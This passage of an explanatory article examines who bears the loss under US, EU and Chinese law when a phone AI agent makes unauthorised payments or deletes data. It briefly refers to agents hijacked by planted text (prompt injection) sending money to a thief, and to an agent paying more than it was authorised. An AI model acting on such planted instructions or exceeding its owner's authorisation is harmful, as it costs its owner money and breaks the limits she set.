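The last case is difficult in the United States. Regulation E protects a consumer when a thief obtains her card or password by fraud, but here the thief never had either and only influenced an agent to which the owner had willingly given access.

Separate US rules for credit cards normally limit the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Those rules also recognise "apparent authority", which can arise when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that somebody may act for her. A shop might argue that an agent had this authority if the order came from her usual phone, account and saved card.

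China, too, has few settled rules on how to divide such losses among the bank, the user and the technology company, according to industry analysts cited by Lianhe Zaobao.

### What a confirmation or a log changes

Asking the owner to confirm a payment helps protect her, but her approval may weaken any later claim. If she used her fingerprint to approve $180 to a named account, she will struggle to argue that she didn't consent, even if she barely looked. This is harsh, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

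EU rules generally require strong authentication for online payments, which means at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, the approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the bank doesn't require strong authentication, as exemptions allow for many small purchases, the owner generally doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Her answer to a question from the agent, such as "Shall I book it?", does not replace the bank's check and is mainly evidence of what she told the agent.

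Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. This could expose the false account number in the plumber example. But if the owner goes ahead after a mismatch warning, she is less likely to get a refund.

A log is most useful when the agent exceeded its instructions. It could show that the owner allowed a deposit of $20 and that the agent paid $45 without asking her. It may also weaken her claim by showing that she approved the payment, or saw an alert and did nothing for a week. Banks in the EU and the United States normally have to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, so her claim can succeed without a log. In the EU, a record that somebody used her login is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation.

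Companies need the records too. Lawyers writing for Mondaq warn that a Chinese business may lose a dispute if it can't show where an agent's action came from and who authorised it.

An EU customer normally has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but must do so promptly after learning of it. Android's development code would delete the records of function calls after 30 days, about a year before that period ends.

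### Claims against the shop and the agent company

Even if the bank owes nothing, the owner may be able to cancel the purchase. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The right doesn't cover perishable food, passenger transport or hotel bookings for particular dates, so it would exclude many of the purchases Gemini helps with, such as takeaway meals and taxi rides.

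Buyers in the United States have no general right to cancel an online purchase, so the owner usually depends on the shop's return policy. Most states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. That law dates from 1999, when an "electronic agent" was typically a program that followed fixed rules. Courts have not tested whether an owner is bound by a contract her agent makes after planted text has taken it over.

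She could also claim against the agent company, for example by arguing that it failed to provide the confirmation it had advertised. Google says only that Gemini "aims" to ask, which would make this argument harder. EU law restricts unfair terms in consumer contracts, so a clause that puts every loss on the owner might not be enforceable, but the outcome for a phone agent would depend on the clause's exact wording and the national court.

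The EU's new product liability rules cover software in products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. They can make a manufacturer pay for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted personal data if a defect caused the harm. An owner whose agent erased her recipes might have a claim for the cost of restoring them. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so an owner whose agent sent $180 to a thief would have to rely on her contract with the agent company, payment law or other national law.
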